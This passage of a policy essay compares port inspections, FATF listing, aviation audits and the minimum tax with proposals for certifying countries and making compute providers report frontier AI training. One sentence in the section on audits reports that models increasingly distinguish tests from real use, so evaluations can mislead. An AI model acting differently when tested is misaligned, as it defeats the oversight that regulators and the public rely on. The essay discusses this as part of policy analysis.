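In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Liberia had collected a fee for registering the ship, but France bore the damage from the spill. European governments couldn't make Liberia inspect its ships better, but they could inspect the ships that docked in their own ports. In 1982 fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which port inspectors check foreign ships against international safety rules. An inspector who finds a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. The owner of a ship that earns $20,000 a day would lose $200,000 over ten days of detention.

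The inspectors also check ships from countries that never accepted the rules. The main shipping treaties forbid port states from treating those ships more favourably than ships from member countries, so a host can't protect its shipowners by refusing to join.

The Paris group also ranks flags by their records over three years. Its long-standing formula treats a detention rate of 7% as normal and makes an allowance for luck. After N inspections, a flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

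0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

It goes on the white list if they fall below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

A flag with 1,000 inspections is black-listed at 84 or more detentions, white-listed at 56 or fewer, and grey-listed in between. Inspectors visit ships from badly ranked flags more often, and a ship with a black-listed flag loses access to the region's ports after its third detention in three years.

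The formula disadvantages small registers. A flag with 50 inspections needs a perfect record to reach the white list, while a flag with 1,000 can reach it with more than one ship in twenty detained.

Inspectors in the Paris group detained about 9.5% of the ships they checked in 2000 and about 4% in 2024. The comparison is rough because in 2011 the group changed how it chooses ships. In a 2008 study of Swedish inspections, Pierre Cariou and colleagues found that a ship had 63% fewer defects at its next inspection. The pressure also changed some hosts. Liberia and the Marshall Islands still sell registrations to foreigners, but both have spent years on the white list.

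The worst ships can move to another register, such as that of the Comoros. Many tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil fly such flags and unload in countries outside the Paris group, whose inspectors have little power over ships that never visit their ports.

### Banks and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, has about 40 members and cannot fine anyone. It and its regional partners review how countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Reviewers compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations and its results with 11 desired outcomes. A country with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan. Countries with the worst gaps go on a "black list", and the FATF asks other countries to take measures against them.

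The listing affects a small country mainly through its banks. A Maltese bank that wants to pay a supplier in Texas needs a *correspondent bank*, usually a large one in New York, to hold dollars for it and make the payment. After a listing, the New York bank may ask more questions, charge more or close the account, because one mistake could bring a fine far larger than its profit from the Maltese bank.

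Financial pressure from outside can be severe for a small jurisdiction. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force blacklisted Niue, a Pacific island with about 2,000 people, and the next year two New York banks stopped dollar transfers there. Niue ended its offshore banking licences in 2002.

The average cost is less certain. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of a country's annual output. For an economy of $10 billion, that is $760 million. If a fifteenth of this became lost income, it would cancel the $50 million licence fee in the earlier example of a lax AI host. Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect in records of international payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general fall in cross-border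 bank flows after blacklisting.

Listing does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing to the FATF's standard. Malta, the first EU country on the grey list, improved its records of who owns companies and its work on tax crime, and came off the list in June 2022 after a year.

Small states have complained about unfairness from the start. The first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 places, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Liechtenstein, but no FATF member. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman later tested the rules by sending thousands of emails in which they posed as customers who wanted anonymous companies. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), they reported that firms in tax havens asked for identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

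In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for knowing who owns companies, but it has never grey-listed the country. Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A Delaware company can therefore hide its owners from the federal government more easily than many companies on small islands can hide theirs from their own authorities.

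The FATF has partly addressed the complaint. Since 2024 it has given priority to its own members, to high-income countries and to places with financial sectors above $10 billion. It normally leaves the poorest countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. Under the new rule, the Cayman Islands would still be a priority, but a poor island with two banks normally would not.

### Auditing the aviation regulator

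Aviation officials check the foreign regulator as well as the company. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities and publishes how well each meets international standards. ICAO can't ban planes, but governments can bar them from their airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments since 1992 and can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if their home regulator falls short. Trager and colleagues note that China and the European Union have related policies.

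A low FAA rating usually lets a country's airlines keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexican airlines were under this restriction from May 2021, when the FAA downgraded Mexico, until September 2023. Thailand had the lower rating for more than nine years. American airlines could still add flights to both countries, so a measure that protected passengers also held back American airlines' competitors.

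Flying has become much safer since 1992, but aircraft and pilot training have improved too, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. The best evidence of their effect is what governments do after a bad result. When a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

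A small state has to pay for inspectors who understand engines, pilots' licences and air traffic control, even if it has only a few planes. Six eastern Caribbean countries, including Antigua and Barbuda, share one aviation authority for this reason. Small states that host AI developers could share a testing office in the same way, but they would have to stop competing for the same developers long enough to set it up.

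### A tax the parent company pays

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a French group earns €100 million through a subsidiary on the Isle of Man and pays no tax there. Leaving aside some allowances, France can charge the parent company €15 million. If a group's parent is in a country that hasn't adopted the tax, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

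The island gains nothing by charging less than 15%, because another government collects the difference, so it may as well collect the money itself. The Isle of Man, Jersey and Guernsey introduced a 15% top-up tax on large groups in 2025, and Bermuda began taxing such groups' profits at the same rate. None of them had to raise taxes to French levels. Kanbur and Keen's model of cross-border shopping predicted that small countries could accept roughly this kind of arrangement.

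The allowances favour hosts with real buildings and machines. In 2026 a group can exclude from the top-up tax profits equal to 7.4% of the value of its physical assets in a country plus 9.4% of its payroll there. A group with a €10 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore exclude €740 million of profit on the strength of that asset, while a group with only a registered address in Douglas, the capital of the Isle of Man, could exclude nothing.

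The biggest exemption is for American companies. The United States never adopted the system, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American groups. The other members gave way, and under a deal published in January 2026 they no longer charge groups with an American parent the parent-company tax or its backup. A host with its own 15% tax can still collect it from these groups' local subsidiaries.

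Before the exemption, the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that ran the negotiations, expected the minimum tax to raise $155–192 billion a year. It will now raise less, and hosts have less reason to tax American groups. If Bermuda dropped its tax on them, France couldn't collect the difference. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits under its own rules, often at a lower effective rate. Most frontier developers are American, so for them the system is now much less effective against low-tax hosts.

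### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for frontier AI. Auditors would check whether each country's laws match the standards and whether its officials can enforce them. A country with an excellent AI law would still fail if it had no one able to test a model.

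Their sketch of the standards has three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer needs a licence to train or release a model that takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It describes the data, hardware and training plan beforehand, and the company or an outside tester studies the risks.
- **Companies.** A company that trains such models has to show good security and a record of following the rules.
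- **Data centres.** The operator of a site with, say, more than 1,000 specialised chips can't serve unlicensed developers. It reports its chip purchases and any customer that is training a frontier model.

El Salvador would fall short on all three, since its agency sets no computing threshold and doesn't require registration for training alone.

Certified countries, rather than the organisation itself, would punish El Salvador. They would pass laws against importing products made with AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to export chips and models there. Passing these laws could be a condition of certification. Punishing another country usually takes political capital, and each government would rather leave the job to someone else. Under the proposal, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to organise to stop it. However, if a large market left, other countries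 could reconsider their own import limits.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade limits work. The review found that most kinds of treaty had failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. But countries have their own reasons to obey a trade treaty, so the finding doesn't show that a trade penalty would make them obey an AI treaty. Hoffman's team did, however, identify enforcement as the one design choice that might make other treaties work better.

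In return, the proposal would let small states ask the organisation to inspect their companies, and the states would impose any penalties themselves. If ten small hosts shared an office with the same budget as the UK's AI Security Institute, each would pay £6.6 million a year. That is still about £78 per Manx resident, but a tenth of what the island would pay alone. Buyers abroad might also trust the results more. Hans Blix, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, once compared its inspectors to those of a lift company, whose certificate reassures passengers more than one signed by the building's owner.

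### What data-centre operators could report

A second group of proposals would put the duty on *compute providers*, the companies that run large data centres and rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them with banks, which must know their customers and refuse suspicious payments, and with airlines, which check passengers' identities.

Suppose a company registered in Próspera wants to rent 10,000 chips for 90 days. The provider first finds out who owns the company. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the whole job comes to

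10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The provider reports the job to its government and checks that the customer has any licence required. If the customer lacks one, the provider refuses the job or shuts it down.

A provider already has much of the necessary information because it bills customers for the chips they use. From billing and basic hardware records, it can estimate the size of a job and often tell whether the customer is training a model or just running one. It can't tell what data the customer used or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, unless the customer gives it access to code and data. A government could therefore use the provider's reports to decide which jobs to investigate, but not to determine whether a model is safe.

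The United States began to build such a system. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 called for American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finished the rules. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duties to domestic customers.

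Many frontier developers have close ties to their compute providers or own the data centres themselves. Google would have to report on itself, and Amazon on Anthropic, although Amazon's researchers did find the flaw that led to the June 2026 order. Heim and colleagues say the rules should also cover developers that use their own chips, but a company has less reason to report itself than a bank has to report a customer it has no ties to.

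### Ways around the chokepoints

Certification relies on markets and exports, while the reporting duties rely on data centres. A small host that offers only a legal home can hardly shield its companies from the reporting duties, because they have to rent computers elsewhere, from providers that can identify them. But companies can rent from providers in countries without such duties, which is why Heim and colleagues say many countries need to adopt the scheme. Chip controls can limit how much computing those countries offer.

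A developer could also split a training run among several providers. If the Próspera company rented a quarter of its chips from each of four providers, each would see about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. At the lower threshold of 10²⁴, it would need at least 32 providers, and training one model across that many sites would be slow and awkward. Providers could also send their records to a common register, where customers with the same owner could be identified. Shell companies like those Nussbaum described would make shared ownership harder to detect.

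The import limits have a more basic weakness. A customs officer can inspect a ship or an aircraft, but a car looks the same whether or not its engineers used a model from an uncertified island. Trager and colleagues mention the forestry industry, in which auditors follow certified wood from one owner to the next. Models are harder to follow than wood because they can be copied. If a developer on the island publishes a model's weights, a company in Munich can download them, train them a little further and sell the result as its own. The rule would forbid this, but officials would need reliable records of where every model came from to prove a violation.

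World trade law could also cause problems. If a country banned a Salvadoran model but allowed an equally risky one from its own developers, it would invite a complaint like Antigua's over gambling. However, El Salvador might gain as little from winning as Antigua did.

A host with no exports to lose is even harder for other states to pressure. A developer that already has its chips and keeps its model for its own use is like a tanker that avoids the Paris group's inspections by never visiting its ports.

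Neither proposal directly stops a host from limiting liability. Article 19's exemption for misuse affects what victims can recover after a harm, and a data-centre operator wouldn't notice it. Trager and colleagues want countries to add liability laws to their licences, so auditors could in principle refuse to certify a country that shields developers from foreign victims' claims.

### Who sets the minimum

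A common minimum standard can prevent useful experiments as well as reckless ones. If Rwanda had needed an international certificate based on the usual American rule that pilots must keep their drones in sight, Zipline couldn't have flown blood to distant hospitals there. The United States would then have had less evidence when it later allowed such flights at home. Trager and colleagues answer that each country could choose its own way to meet the standards. That works well if a standard specifies a result, such as keeping a dangerous model off the open internet, but badly if it prescribes one method.

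People also disagree about when anyone knows enough to set a minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report finds a similar conflict over open models, which help researchers and countries with little money but have safeguards that are easier to remove. A ban on open models from uncertified countries might therefore protect people from misuse but deprive a hospital in Freetown of the only system it can afford.

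Large states might write the standards to protect their own companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up on the Isle of Man might close. Two of the twelve people who wrote the certification proposal worked at Microsoft, which would probably get its licence easily. The twelve suggest a governing board that balances countries with and without frontier developers, but they also discuss reserving seats for the most advanced countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because those countries might otherwise stay out.

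Audits can miss the danger a permissive host poses. The FATF took the Bahamas off its grey list in December 2020, and FTX had a Bahamian licence within nine months. The reviewers were looking for money laundering, as Estonia's crypto regulator was, so even a fair review would probably have missed the risk to FTX's customers. Auditors of AI regulators would face a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a country's testers could follow every procedure and still get a misleading result.

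Auditors could also be a risk, because an inspector who learns how a leading developer trains its models could pass the method to a rival government. Trager and colleagues would let home countries inspect their own most advanced companies. This protects secrets, but outsiders would then check El Salvador's companies more closely than America's.

The most serious objection to a system aimed at small hosts is that large countries may be the permissive ones. If auditors failed both El Salvador and the United States, Germany could stop buying Salvadoran AI with almost no disruption, but to stop buying American AI it would have to replace much of the software in its offices and hospitals. It would probably look for a way to exempt the United States, as the countries behind the global minimum tax did.

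Foreign regulators have occasionally restricted a product that a large state still allowed. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the FAA at first let the aircraft keep flying. China grounded it on 11 March, and the EU, Singapore and many others did so on 12 March. The United States followed on 13 March. The foreign governments controlled their own airspace and had other aircraft to use, and two crashes within five months were strong evidence that the plane was unsafe. It would be much harder to act against an AI model that might be dangerous but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

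### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had set up anything like the certification scheme by early December 2026, but leaders had signed or proposed several weaker commitments within about ten weeks.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models reach dangerous abilities. The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed it. The countries include Singapore, Estonia, Ireland, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so some states that compete for technology companies at least say they want common rules. The United States and China did not endorse the call, and it contains no penalty for a country that stays outside.

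On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Reuters report "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) identifies the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and says they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

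These promises apply to companies rather than places. If OpenAI moved its riskiest tests to a small island, it would presumably still owe the White House an audit, but the accord would put no pressure on the island itself. A developer that never signed has no obligations under the accord, wherever it is.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The signatories promised common methods for testing frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and quick warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Lists of the signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten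 companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the call, although the American Treasury secretary joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak. The call sets no common limit on risk, and developers promise to support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate".

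In one passage relevant to permissive hosts, the governments recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". El Salvador's Article 19 goes against this by releasing developers from responsibility for some harm abroad. But El Salvador hasn't signed, and the signatories didn't agree to refuse its models or its companies' requests for computing power. The Dutch list names the Kingdom of the Netherlands, which includes Curaçao, but a declaration without binding duties would do little against a lax AI licence there.

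Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so it is a better place to ask them than Paris was.

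El Salvador, Honduras and the Isle of Man are not G20 members, but Britain handles the Isle of Man's international relations and could extend a binding treaty to the island, normally with its consent. So far, Britain has announced no plan for G20 members to deny chips, cloud services or market access to a host that rejects the compact.

The UN includes nearly every sovereign state that might become a host. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". El Salvador could join those talks and help write the rules, but it could also refuse to accept them. Guterres's call leaves open how other members would respond if it did.
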